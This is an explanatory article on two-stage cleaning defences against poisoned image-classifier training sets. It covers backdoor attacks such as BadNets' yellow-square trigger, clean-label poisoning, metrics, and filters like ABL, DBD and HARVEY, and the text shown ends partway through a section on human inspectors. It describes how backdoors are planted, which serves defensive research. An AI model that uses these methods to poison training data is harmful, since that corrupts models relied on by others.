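# Two-stage cleaning of poisoned training sets

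## Poisoned training sets and the two errors of a filter

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. Two-stage cleaning is a family of defences against it. The defender first selects the training samples that look reliable, then sorts the doubtful ones, removes their labels or repairs them, so that many can still be used for training. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Each training sample for such a classifier is a picture with its class label.

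Poisoning is possible because few organisations make all their own training data. Gathering and labelling pictures takes time and money, so many users train their own models on data from outside repositories, which an attacker may already have tampered with. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) treats this as one of the main situations in which poisoning can happen.

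### How a backdoor gets into a model

A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger pattern in the input and an answer the attacker chose. In the standard example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) planted a backdoor in a system that reads American traffic signs. Their dataset held 8,612 images with signs, each classed as stop, speed limit or warning. They made copies of some stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit", and added them to the training set.

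During ordinary training, the model adjusts its weights until its predictions match the labels, and on the altered images the yellow square is the best clue to the label. The model therefore learns to recognize normal signs from the normal images and learns to link the square to the speed-limit label from the altered ones. In the test, it classified 90.3 percent of stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3 percent, against 90.0 percent for a model without the backdoor. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3 to 82.9 percent, but a user who checked only the average would have had little reason to worry. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95 percent confidence.

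The attacker in that experiment ran the whole training, as could happen when a company outsources the job. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that altered data alone can be enough. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set, yet the attack worked more than 90 percent of the time after around 50 images were added to a face-recognition set of about 600,000. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) ran six attacks on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Four of the six succeeded almost every time with 250 pictures, or 0.5 percent of the set, poisoned.

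### Dirty labels, clean labels and single targets

The stop-sign attack is an example of dirty-label poisoning, which gives the altered samples a wrong label. Someone looking through the data could notice that a stop sign was labeled "speed limit", whether or not they noticed the yellow square. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so each label still matches its picture.

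In that case, the model has a less obvious reason to learn the trigger, because the normal content of the picture already predicts the label. Attackers usually distort the picture slightly before adding the trigger, as *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes. The distortion makes the normal content harder to use, so the trigger becomes the easier clue. Clean-label attacks are stealthier but weaker, and sometimes they create no backdoor at all. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) left the clean-label attack out of its tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger picture set, because the attack did not work there. Clean-label attacks are still the natural choice wherever the defender assigns the labels. For example, *Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) points out that somebody who posts a photograph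 online has no say in how a data collector later labels it.

A backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger. Other poisoning attacks use no trigger and aim at a single input. The attacker chooses one photograph and alters training data so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers usually call these targeted attacks, but many papers also call a backdoor "targeted" when it makes the model predict one chosen class.

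Five backdoor attacks turn up again and again in the experiments:

- BadNets stamps a fixed patch on a picture and changes its label to the target class.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second image faintly into the whole picture, replacing the picture $x$ with $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $k$ is the second image (a Hello Kitty cartoon in one test) and $\alpha$ sets its strength.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, bends the picture slightly along a fixed, smooth pattern of distortion and adds no new content.
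- The input-aware attack uses a second network to generate a different trigger for every picture, as Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, explain.
- The clean-label attack, often abbreviated CLB, distorts pictures of the target class and adds a trigger while keeping their labels.

Nguyen and Tran gave their attacker control of the training as well. Studies of data cleaning borrow only the altered pictures.

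### What each side can do, and how to keep score

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what attacker and defender can do, is much the same across the literature on cleaning. The attacker can change training samples and, in dirty-label attacks, their labels, but not the model's design, the training code or the training run. The defender controls all of these but does not know the trigger, the target class or the share of altered samples. Li and colleagues add that the defender may not even know whether the set is poisoned. Some methods require a little more. For example, *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the defender has ten pictures per class that are known to be clean.

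Three quantities describe an attack and the defence against it. The poison rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. With $N_p$ altered samples in a set of $N$, it is

$$\rho = \frac{N_p}{N}.$$

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the trained model $f$ classifies correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y],$$

where $x$ is a test picture and $y$ its true class. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attack inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. For a backdoor with target class $y_t$, and with $T(x)$ standing for the picture after the attacker has added the trigger,

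$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t].$$

The condition after the bar restricts the count to pictures from classes other than the target class. Gao and colleagues count this way, while the general formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues omits the condition. The difference matters when the ASR is low. Without the condition, a model with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 10 percent on a test set with ten equal classes, because it would classify the target-class pictures correctly.

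Even with the condition, a harmless model rarely scores zero. If it classifies 94 percent of pictures correctly and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, it will put about 0.7 percent of the pictures from other classes in the target class by accident. An ASR of 1 percent is therefore weak evidence of a surviving backdoor. An attack on one chosen photograph either succeeds or fails on each trained model, so measuring its success rate requires repeating the attack many times.

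Authors often give the poison rate of a clean-label attack as a share of the target class. Gao and colleagues poisoned 25 percent of that class, which on CIFAR-10 is 2.5 percent of the whole training set.

An experimenter can compute all three numbers, but the defender in the threat model can estimate only clean accuracy and doesn't have the trigger needed to test for the backdoor.

### The one-stage filter

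The obvious defence is a filter. It gives every training sample a suspicion score $s$, deletes the samples that score above some threshold $t$, and passes the rest to ordinary training. Poisoned samples that score below the threshold stay in the set, and clean samples that score above it disappear. As shares, these two errors are

$$M(t) = \Pr[s \le t \mid \text{poisoned}], \qquad F(t) = \Pr[s > t \mid \text{clean}].$$

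$M$ is the share of the poison that the filter keeps, and $F$ is the share of the clean data that it deletes.

Poison that a filter misses is dangerous because an attacker needs so little of it. Li and colleagues found that several strong attacks still work with only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. Deleting clean data lowers accuracy, and the defender can lose that accuracy without gaining any protection, since the set may have been clean all along. Zhao and Wressnegger trained on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and reached 94.6 percent clean accuracy with ordinary training, but only 83.4 percent with ABL, Li and colleagues' method, a drop of about eleven points. ABL does more than filter, though. It isolates a few suspicious samples and then trains the model to unlearn them, and other parts of its training schedule may also have contributed to the drop.

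Raising the threshold lowers $F$ and raises $M$, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold brings both errors to zero, because the scores of clean hard samples overlap with those of poisoned samples. Clean hard samples are unaltered samples that the model finds difficult, such as a bird half hidden by leaves or a truck from an odd angle. Suppose that the suspicion score is the loss, which measures how badly the model's prediction fits the label. A dirty-label poisoned sample can have a high loss because its label is wrong, and a hard sample can have the same loss because the model cannot yet recognise what is in the picture.

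Gao and colleagues observed this overlap partway through their training procedure, under a BadNets attack. Most clean pictures had losses near zero, but some had losses as high as those of the poisoned pictures. Which pictures are hard depends on the state of the model, so the set of hard pictures changes during training.

A little arithmetic shows how tightly the overlap binds the filter. Let a share $h$ of the clean samples be hard, and let their scores have the same distribution as those of the poison. Any threshold that deletes a given fraction of the poison then deletes the same fraction of the hard samples, and so

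$$F(t) \ge h\,(1 - M(t)).$$

If a tenth of the clean data is hard and the defender wants to remove 99 percent of the poison, the filter must delete at least 9.9 percent of the clean data for any choice of $t$. To delete less, the defender needs a different score or another way of handling the samples in the overlap.

The loss is also concentrated on pictures that the model has not yet learned. When Gao and colleagues switched off the step that recovers clean hard samples, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only about 80 percent, compared with about 93 percent for the full method in their main tests. The gap is only a rough guide because the main tests mostly used a lower poison rate. The unrecovered samples were still used in training, without their labels, so deleting them outright might have lowered accuracy further.

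Clean and poisoned samples can also overlap at low losses. A model trained on the whole poisoned set learns the trigger quickly, so poisoned samples end up with unusually low losses. A filter would then delete low-loss samples, which puts easy clean pictures at risk. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) found in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that some clean samples still had losses similar to those of poisoned samples after such training, and concluded that a fixed threshold cannot split the set precisely. Measuring losses later in training does not solve the problem either. According to Li and colleagues, some poisoned samples can still have high losses around the fifth pass through the data, and many clean samples have low losses beyond the twentieth.

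### Splitting first, deciding later

Two-stage cleaning drops the demand that one threshold settle the fate of every sample. Huang and colleagues say outright that their method, DBD, does not try to separate poisoned from clean samples accurately. It only tries to keep poison out of the part that it trusts. The general procedure is:

1. Score all samples and admit only the least suspicious to a reliable part. The cut can be strict, because a clean sample that misses it is not yet lost.
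2. Go back to everything else, the unreliable part, and recover what is usable: sort the samples again with a better-informed model, train on the pictures without their labels, or alter the pictures so that the poison stops working.

The baseline for judging the second stage is reliable-only training, in which the defender trains on the reliable part and discards the rest. It can be hard to beat. The 2026 method of Zhao and Wressnegger keeps only about 55 percent of CIFAR-10, deliberately choosing clean samples about which the model is uncertain. Average clean accuracy was still 94.4 percent, the same as with no defence, because the method kept the informative samples. A second stage can help more when the first stage keeps mainly easy samples.

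Papers use different names for the two parts:

| Method | Reliable part | Unreliable part |
|---|---|---|
| DBD, Huang and colleagues | high-credible samples | low-credible samples |
| ASD, Gao and colleagues | clean data pool | polluted data pool |
| Mendata, Huang and colleagues | reference data | untrusted data |
| HARVEY, Zhao and Wressnegger | benign set | poisoned set |

The names on the right can be misleading, because most samples in the unreliable part are usually clean. HARVEY, the 2025 method, first puts half of the training data into its "poisoned set". At the 10 percent poison rate used in most of its tests, at least four fifths of that set is clean.

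## What splitting does to the poison rate and the size of the clean set

A second stage recovers clean samples but also brings back some poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for a cleaned training set: the attack should fail, accuracy should stay close to what the original clean data would have given, and the defender should discard few samples. These requirements conflict, because a defender who deletes nearly everything stops the attack but ruins the model. Simple arithmetic shows how far a defender has to compromise on one requirement to do better on another.

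### Counting what survives

Suppose a training set has $C$ clean and $P$ poisoned samples. The first stage puts $c_1$ clean and $p_1$ poisoned samples in the reliable part. The second stage filters everything else, catching a share $t$ of the poison there and wrongly rejecting a share $f$ of the clean samples. (The letter $t$ stood for a threshold in the one-stage filter. From here on it is the share of poison caught.) The clean samples kept, $K$, and the leftover poison, $L$, are then

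$$K = c_1 + (1-f)(C-c_1), \qquad L = p_1 + (1-t)(P-p_1),$$

and the poison rate of the final training set is $L/(K+L)$.

In a hypothetical example, a set has 50,000 samples, 500 of them poisoned. The reliable part holds 24,750 clean and 5 poisoned samples, which leaves 24,750 clean and 495 poisoned samples in the unreliable part. With $t = 96\%$ and $f = 10\%$, the second stage keeps 22,275 of the clean samples in the unreliable part and, on average, 19.8 of the poisoned ones.

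| Training set | Clean samples | Poisoned samples | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 49,500 | 500 | 1% |
| Reliable part only | 24,750 | 5 | 0.02% |
| Reliable part plus filtered rest | 47,025 | about 25 | 0.05% |
| Same filter applied once to everything | 44,550 | 20 | 0.04% |

Compared with reliable-only training, the second stage nearly doubles the amount of clean data. It also increases the number of poisoned samples fivefold and the poison rate by a factor of 2.6, though both remain far below their original levels. Whether the number of poisoned samples or the poison rate has more effect on the attack success rate depends on the attack.

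The last row of the table is the fairer test of splitting, because it uses the same filter without a first stage. A single pass keeps $(1-f)C$ clean and $(1-t)P$ poisoned samples. Subtracting these from $K$ and $L$ gives

$$K - (1-f)C = f c_1, \qquad L - (1-t)P = t p_1.$$

Splitting first therefore keeps $f c_1$ clean samples that the filter would have rejected, but it also keeps $t p_1$ poisoned samples that the filter would have caught. In the example, it keeps 2,475 more clean samples and 4.8 more poisoned ones, or about 516 clean samples for each extra poisoned one. If the training set was never poisoned, splitting first keeps the extra clean samples without letting in any poisoned ones.

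The subtraction assumes that the filter makes errors at the same rate in both parts, and it probably doesn't. The first stage tends to pick easy samples, which the filter would rarely have rejected. If $f_r$ and $t_r$ are the values of $f$ and $t$ inside the reliable part, splitting keeps $f_r c_1$ more clean samples and $t_r p_1$ more poisoned ones than the single pass. Suppose that all 4,950 clean samples rejected in the single pass lie in the unreliable part. Then the filter rejects 20 percent of the clean samples there, and both procedures keep 44,550 clean samples. A first stage that ranks samples by the same score as the filter will come close to this case. To do better, the second stage needs information that the single filter lacked, such as a model trained on the reliable part.

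### When the poison rate goes down

The second stage can also lower the poison rate below that of the reliable part. Mixing two sets gives a rate between their own rates, so the samples that the second stage adds must be cleaner than those already there:

$$\frac{(1-t)(P-p_1)}{(1-f)(C-c_1)} < \frac{p_1}{c_1}.$$

The example fails this test by a wide margin. Its reliable part has one poisoned sample for every 4,950 clean ones, so to pass, the 22,275 recovered clean samples could come with at most 4.5 poisoned ones. That would require the second stage to catch more than 99 percent of the poison, but it catches only 96 percent.

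A dirtier reliable part makes the test easier to pass. In their Mendata experiments, Huang and colleagues describe a reliable part by its precision $q$, the share of it that is clean, and its recall $r$, the share of all clean data that it contains. In the notation used here,

$$c_1 = rC, \qquad p_1 = rC\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

One of their detectors compares each picture with its nearest neighbours and selects those whose labels agree best with their neighbours' labels. Against a clean-label backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned pictures, it selected 10,000 pictures with a precision of 99.44 percent. About 56 of them were poisoned, while picking at random would have given 100. Against a targeted attack, precision was 98.5 percent, so about 150 were poisoned, which is worse than random.

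The reliable part has 56 poisoned pictures among 10,000, a poison rate of 0.56 percent. Adding the pictures from the rest that pass the example's filter ($t = 96\%$, $f = 10\%$) would bring the total to about 45,500 clean and 74 poisoned pictures, a rate of 0.16 percent. The rate would fall by more than two thirds, but the number of poisoned pictures would rise by about a third.

$L$ can never be lower than $p_1$, since it equals $p_1$ plus a non-negative term. Even a perfect second stage leaves the poison that the first stage trusted. The only way to remove that poison is to revisit the first stage's decisions. Gao and colleagues redraw their two pools during training, so a poisoned picture can be moved out of the clean pool. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) describes a filter that rejects samples for which a deliberately poisoned model's predictions are very certain. The method starts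 with a strict threshold because a loose one would discard many clean samples. As the model learns the trigger, its predictions on the remaining poisoned samples become more certain, and those samples drop out of the trusted set.

### What values the two shares take

These calculations are only as accurate as the values of $t$ and $f$. Papers often report precision and recall instead, but these are easy to convert. Zhao and Wressnegger report that when HARVEY was tested against the WaNet attack on CIFAR-10, the rejected set contained 98.54 percent of the poison, and 67.37 percent of the rejected samples were poisoned. The training set had 5,000 poisoned pictures, so HARVEY missed 73 of them and rejected about 2,390 clean ones, which gives its two stages together an $f$ of 5.3 percent. The kept set then has a poison rate of $73/42{,}687$, or 0.17 percent, the same figure they measured.

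When poison is rare, precision can make a filter look worse than it is. If HARVEY had the same $t$ and $f$ on a set with 1 percent poison, fewer than one in six of the samples it rejected would be poisoned, even though each clean sample would be no more likely to be rejected.

Filters differ widely in how many poisoned and clean pictures they remove. Han and colleagues start from 22 training pictures of known status, two of them poisoned, and flag pictures that resemble the poisoned ones. Against one targeted attack on CIFAR-10, their method caught 96 percent of the 500 poisoned pictures and rejected 0.8 percent of the clean ones. Another method, EPIC, caught 12 percent of the poisoned pictures and rejected 41 percent of the clean ones. The attack still succeeded in one trial out of twenty against each method, so these rates alone are not enough to judge how well a defence works.

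In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for image-text pairs against 19 attacks. On average, it caught 98.4 percent of the poison and rejected 5.4 percent of the clean pairs, though the share of clean pairs rejected ranged from zero to 16 percent. On data with no poison, it removed 5 to 10 percent of the pairs when they came from one source and 20 percent when the sources were mixed. A good filter can therefore reach the values in the 50,000-sample example, but a defender cannot count on them.

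Neither share is fixed for a given filter. In one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates tested between zero and 5 percent, but at 20 percent it removed enough to lower the ASR to 4 percent. Splitting may help a filter like this because it concentrates the poison. In the example, the unreliable part has a poison rate of almost 2 percent, twice that of the whole set.

Poison in the reliable part has the opposite effect, because a second stage that learns from that part what clean data looks like can learn the wrong thing. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that a single poisoned sample in the trusted set was enough to push one detector below random guessing. So the poison measured by $p_1$ can do damage in two ways, by staying in the training set and by lowering $t$ for everything else. This also weakens the calculation with 56 poisoned pictures, which relies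 on the second stage still catching 96 percent of the rest.

Poison is also usually concentrated in one class. If the 50,000-sample example had ten equal classes and a clean-label attack, the 25 leftover samples would make up about 0.6 percent of the target class, compared with 0.05 percent overall. Wrongly rejected clean samples can be concentrated there too. Before HARVEY's last sorting step, most of the clean pictures from the target class are still in its poisoned set, and Zhao and Wressnegger found that training without them gave low accuracy. An overall $f$ of 5 percent could mean losing half of one of the ten classes.

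### Samples that come back changed

So far every sample in the unreliable part has been either kept as it was or deleted. A defender who repairs the pictures keeps all of them, and the sums need different quantities. Let $e$ be the share of the unreliable part's poison that the repair disarms, and let $v$ be the worth of a repaired clean picture for training, as a fraction of an untouched one. Then

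$$K = c_1 + v(C-c_1), \qquad L = p_1 + (1-e)(P-p_1).$$

The formulas have the same form as before, with $v$ in place of $1-f$ and $e$ in place of $t$. For clean data, repair beats deletion when $v > 1-f$. If the filter rejects 10 percent of the clean samples, repaired pictures must keep more than 90 percent of their value. But $K$ is now an effective number rather than a count, and a defender can only estimate $v$ by training models and comparing them. The poison rate is also no longer informative, because it stays at 1 percent however well the repair works. It counts every sample the attacker altered, including those the repair made harmless.

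Repairing only the image suits clean-label attacks, because the label is already correct and the repaired sample is usable. After a dirty-label attack, a stop sign with its yellow square removed would still have the wrong label, "speed limit".

Changing the labels addresses that problem. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, train a model on the samples that look clean and use it to relabel the suspicious ones. A suspicious sample returns to the clean set only if it would push the model's weights in nearly the same direction as a typical sample of its new class. Some clean samples will return with a wrong label, an error that the original calculation does not include, and Lin and colleagues do not claim that the check lowers the share of wrong labels in every subset it selects. A poisoned picture that returns with its true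 label may even help, because the model then sees the trigger with a label other than the target class. In a clean-label attack, however, the true label is the target class, so correct relabelling returns the poison to the clean set.

The third possibility is to drop the labels and keep the pictures. The number of labelled clean samples stays at $c_1$, while the other $C-c_1$ pictures contribute only through what the model can learn without labels, usually by guessing a label and training on its own guess. All the attacker's labels in the unreliable part disappear, but some can return as guesses. If the model assigns a share $s$ of those poisoned pictures to the target class,

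$$L = p_1 + s(P-p_1).$$

For a dirty-label attack, $s$ depends heavily on $p_1$. If the reliable part contains enough poison to teach the model the trigger, the model will also give the attacker's label to the unlabelled poisoned pictures and train on those labels. If the reliable part is clean, $s$ should be close to the ordinary error rate. When Zhao and Wressnegger trained on HARVEY's rejected samples in this way instead of deleting them, ASR fell slightly for all four attacks they tried. For WaNet, it fell from 1.22 to 0.48 percent, but both figures are close to what a harmless model would score, so the drop is weak evidence about the backdoor.

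### A break-even rule

Suppose that a second stage raises clean accuracy by $\Delta A$ and ASR by $\Delta S$, compared with reliable-only training. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the model will be used. Let $n_o$ be the number of ordinary inputs per month and $k_o$ the cost of getting one wrong, and let $n_a$ be the number of attack inputs and $k_a$ the cost of a successful attack. The second stage is worth accepting if

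$$n_o k_o\,\Delta A > n_a k_a\,\Delta S.$$

Like the 50,000-sample example, this rule is an illustration, not a published result. A hypothetical model classifies a million ordinary pictures a month, and each ordinary error costs 1 dollar while each successful attack costs 10,000. If the second stage adds one percentage point of accuracy and half a point of ASR, it saves 10,000 dollars a month but costs an average of 50 dollars per attack attempt, so it saves money overall if there are fewer than 200 attempts a month. In one Mendata test, repair raised clean accuracy from 77.8 to 88.2 percent and ASR from 4.7 to 5.1 percent. With the same volume and costs, that repair would break even at about 2,700 attempts a month.

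$\Delta S$ is hard to estimate because the defender cannot measure it without the trigger. Inferring it from the share of poison caught is risky. Li and colleagues report that TraceGuard caught 91 percent of the poison from one attack, but the attack still succeeded 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 93.1 percent without filtering. A defender could plant a known backdoor in a copy of the data and measure $\Delta S$ there, but the real attack may behave differently.

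The rule also treats the number of attacks as fixed and every success as equally harmful. An attacker who learns that the backdoor works will use it more often. When an attacker needs only one success, as in getting past a face-recognition lock, the harm depends on the chance that at least one attempt works. With 100 independent attempts, raising ASR from 1 to 2 percent raises that chance from 63 to 87 percent.

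## First stage: choosing the samples to trust

The first stage should keep poison out of the reliable part, even if it leaves out much of the clean data. The second stage can still recover a clean image that was left out, but a poisoned image in the reliable part usually stays there and can mislead the second stage.

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defences that need a small set of clean samples, called the base set, to see how little poison in that set would do harm. One was the detector that fell below random guessing after a single poisoned sample. Another was I-BAU, which repairs a model that already has a backdoor. It stamps a trigger on some pictures in the base set and trains the model to classify them correctly, to break the link between the trigger and the wrong label. The test model was trained on GTSRB, a set of about 39,000 pictures of German traffic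 signs, and its backdoor had an ASR of 97.4 percent. With 1,000 clean pictures, I-BAU lowered the ASR to 12.6 percent. When eight of the 1,000 pictures were poisoned, it lowered the ASR only to 81.8 percent.

Neural Cleanse, which also repairs models, did somewhat better, though 30 poisoned pictures in 1,000 still raised its ASR from 18.8 to 62.7 percent. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to I-BAU stamping fewer pictures, so that a handful of poisoned pictures can outweigh them. Plain labelling errors did less damage. MW-Net, a method for training on partly mislabelled data, lost about nine points of accuracy when 20 of the 100 pictures in its base set had wrong labels.

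I-BAU and Neural Cleanse start from a model with a working backdoor, so the poisoned pictures in the base set only have to preserve it. A model trained from scratch on the reliable part would have to learn the trigger from those few pictures, which is harder. The result for eight pictures in 1,000 therefore applies most directly to second stages that repair a backdoored model.

### Training loss

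The cheapest signal is the training loss, because ordinary training computes it anyway. If the model gives a picture's label the probability $p_y$, the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_y.$$

The meaning of a low loss depends on how the model was trained. A model trained on all the labels learns the trigger quickly, because the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned picture while the clean pictures of a class vary. In such a model, a very low loss is a sign that the sample is poisoned.

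A model may not have learned the backdoor, for example because it started from a few pictures known to be clean, as in ASD. Such a model ignores the trigger, so it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a stop sign and gives the label "speed limit" a low probability. If the backdoored model gives that label a probability of 0.99 and this model gives it 0.02, the losses are 0.01 and 3.9. In the model without the backdoor, a low loss marks clean data. A defender who applies the rule for one model to the other will put the poison in the reliable part.

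Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the 2021 method of Li and colleagues, uses the first kind of model. To widen the gap between poisoned and clean pictures, it replaces the loss during early training with

$$\ell_{\text{ABL}} = \operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell,$$

where $\gamma$ is a floor, often 0.5. When a picture's loss drops below the floor, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean pictures end up hovering near the floor, while the loss on many poisoned pictures falls so quickly that it drops well below. After 20 passes through the data, ABL isolates the 1 percent of pictures with the lowest loss. It then trains on the rest and finally makes the model unlearn the isolated pictures.

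ABL picks out poisoned samples, but the samples it leaves behind can't be trusted to be clean. If 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set is poisoned, that is 2,500 pictures, and ABL isolates only 500. At least 2,000 poisoned pictures remain, and the method relies on unlearning to undo their effect on the model.

Recent tests of ABL gave uneven results. Zhao and Wressnegger ran it in 2026 against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5 percent poison. ASR averaged 25.6 percent, and clean accuracy averaged 88.6 percent, compared with 94.4 percent for ordinary training. ASR was 0.4 percent for BadNets. For WaNet it averaged 60 percent over five runs with a standard deviation of 49 points, so the defence must have worked in some runs and failed in others. On GTSRB, the average ASR was 57.6 percent. Zhao and Wressnegger used $\gamma = 0.5$ throughout. The best value differs between attacks, but a defender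 who does not know the attack could not have tuned it either.

#### Symmetric cross-entropy

DBD uses the second kind of model. It first learns features from the pictures without their labels, then fits only the final layer to the labels for ten passes, and trusts the half of the data with the lowest loss. Its loss is the symmetric cross-entropy, which researchers developed for data with wrong labels. Let $q_c$ be 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class, and let $p_c$ be the model's probability for class $c$. Then

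$$\ell_{\text{SCE}} = -\alpha \sum_c q_c \log p_c \;-\; \beta \sum_c p_c \log q_c.$$

The first sum is the usual cross-entropy. The second swaps the label and the prediction, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two. Since $\log 0$ is undefined, a fixed negative number $-A$ replaces it, and the formula becomes

$$\ell_{\text{SCE}} = -\alpha \log p_y + \beta A\,(1 - p_y).$$

The new term is at most $\beta A$. Its effect on the model's weights also fades when $p_y$ is close to zero, so it pushes the model less toward labels that the model rates as very unlikely. That should help keep the loss on wrongly labelled pictures high. But both terms fall as $p_y$ rises, so for any fixed model, symmetric cross-entropy ranks the pictures in the same order as ordinary cross-entropy. It can change which pictures the defender trusts only if the defender also trains the model with it.

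Reports of how well DBD works disagree sharply. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, found an ASR of 100 percent for BadNets on CIFAR-10 after DBD, and suspected that the symmetric cross-entropy had failed to separate the samples. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, DBD lowered the ASR to 2.2 percent for BadNets and 7.3 percent for Blend, but the input-aware attack still succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, DBD stopped none of seven attacks. The two studies used different poison rates, 10 and 5 percent, but this alone hardly explains a gap of nearly 98 points on the same attack.

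#### Choosing the wrong direction

Zeng and colleagues tested a simple selection rule based on early loss. For each of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, they trained a model on the full poisoned dataset for five passes and trusted the 1,000 pictures with the highest loss, on the theory that the model learns poison first. For six of the attacks, the selection contained more poison than a random choice would have. The rule did especially badly against random label flipping, which gives a fifth of the pictures wrong labels and adds no trigger. Those pictures are hard to learn, so their loss stays high, and they made up about nine tenths of the selection.

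Reversing the rule would have helped against label flipping but hurt against a backdoor that the model learns early. A defender who has only this signal and does not know the attack cannot safely choose either the rule or its reverse.

### Agreement with nearest neighbours

A second approach compares each picture's label with the labels of similar pictures. The defender passes every picture through a neural network and records its features, the numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a class. Pictures that look alike to the network have similar features. For each picture $x$ with label $y$, the defender finds the $k$ pictures with the closest features, $N_k(x)$, and computes the share that have the same label:

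$$a(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(x)} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y].$$

The pictures with the highest agreement form the reliable part. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" should lie among other stop signs. If two of its 50 nearest neighbours are labelled "speed limit" and the other 48 are labelled "stop", its agreement is only 0.04.

This works if the features reflect what is in the picture and ignore the trigger. Chen and colleagues show that in a backdoored model, poisoned pictures of quite different objects gather in one cluster because the trigger dominates their features. The nearest neighbours of a poisoned picture are then other poisoned pictures with the same label, so its agreement is close to 1. Choosing $k$ larger than the cluster would expose the poisoned pictures, but the defender does not know how many the attacker altered. It is safer to take the features from a network that learned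 them without these labels.

Even good features help less against clean-label attacks, because a poisoned picture of the target class belongs among its neighbours and shares their label. This could explain why the Mendata selection described earlier contained more than half as much clean-label poison as a random choice would have. The signal also favours typical pictures, so a strict selection puts many clean but hard samples in the unreliable part.

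### Sensitivity to rotation and shifting

The clustering that spoils the neighbour test can also reveal poison. Chen and colleagues noticed that rotating a poisoned picture moves its features out of the cluster. The model has learned the trigger as one exact pattern, which rotation disturbs, so the features move towards those of the object actually in the picture. Rotating a clean picture usually changes its features much less.

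Their selection has four steps:

1. Train a model on the whole set for two passes, which is enough for it to learn the backdoor.
2. Fine-tune it briefly so that the average features of different classes move apart.
3. Rotate and shift each picture $x$ at random to get $R(x)$, and measure how far its features $\phi$ move:

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(R(x)) \rVert^2.$$

4. Put the 20 percent of pictures with the smallest $\Delta$ in a clean group and the 5 percent with the largest in a poisoned group. The other 75 percent are uncertain.

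The second step is needed for clean-label attacks. In a dirty-label attack, a rotated picture moves far from the poisoned cluster to a different class. In a clean-label attack, the object already belongs to the target class and the poisoned cluster lies right beside that class, so the picture moves only a short distance. Without the second step, the poisoned pictures mix with the clean ones. Pushing the classes apart also separated the two clusters within the target class.

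On CIFAR-10, the clean group has 10,000 pictures, and typically only a handful of them, such as five, are poisoned. The poisoned group is less informative. The dirty-label attacks altered 4,500 pictures, but the group holds only 2,500, so at least 2,000 poisoned pictures remain among the 37,500 uncertain ones, which is more than 5 percent. The clean-label attacks altered only 500 pictures, so most of the "poisoned" group must be clean. This is why the version of the method that trains a new model uses labels only from the clean group when it learns features.

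That version averaged 91.7 percent clean accuracy and 1.2 percent ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the averages over four attacks were 67.8 and 0.05 percent. Chen and colleagues also tried other signals in the version that repairs a backdoored model. With the symmetric cross-entropy, ASR exceeded clean accuracy for three of four attacks. With ABL's loss, the defence worked against most attacks, but Blend's ASR was still 24.7 percent. With feature movement, ASR stayed below 0.5 percent for all four. Symmetric cross-entropy would be expected to do poorly if they computed it in a backdoored model, where low loss is a sign of poisoning.

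The method depends on a transformation that damages the trigger. Flipping an image twice restores the original, so it doesn't help identify poisoned samples, and erasing a random rectangle often misses the trigger. An attacker could presumably design a trigger that survives rotation. When the clean group grew to 80 percent of the data, it included poisoned samples and the attack success rate (ASR) rose. When the poison rate was 5 percent instead of 10, BadNets still had an ASR of 9.4 percent against the version of the method that trains from scratch.

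### Human inspectors

Zeng and colleagues tested how well people can judge whether a picture is clean. They recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with 100 pictures altered by a different attack. Three people inspected each set. They saw the pictures with their labels and marked those that seemed altered or wrongly labelled.

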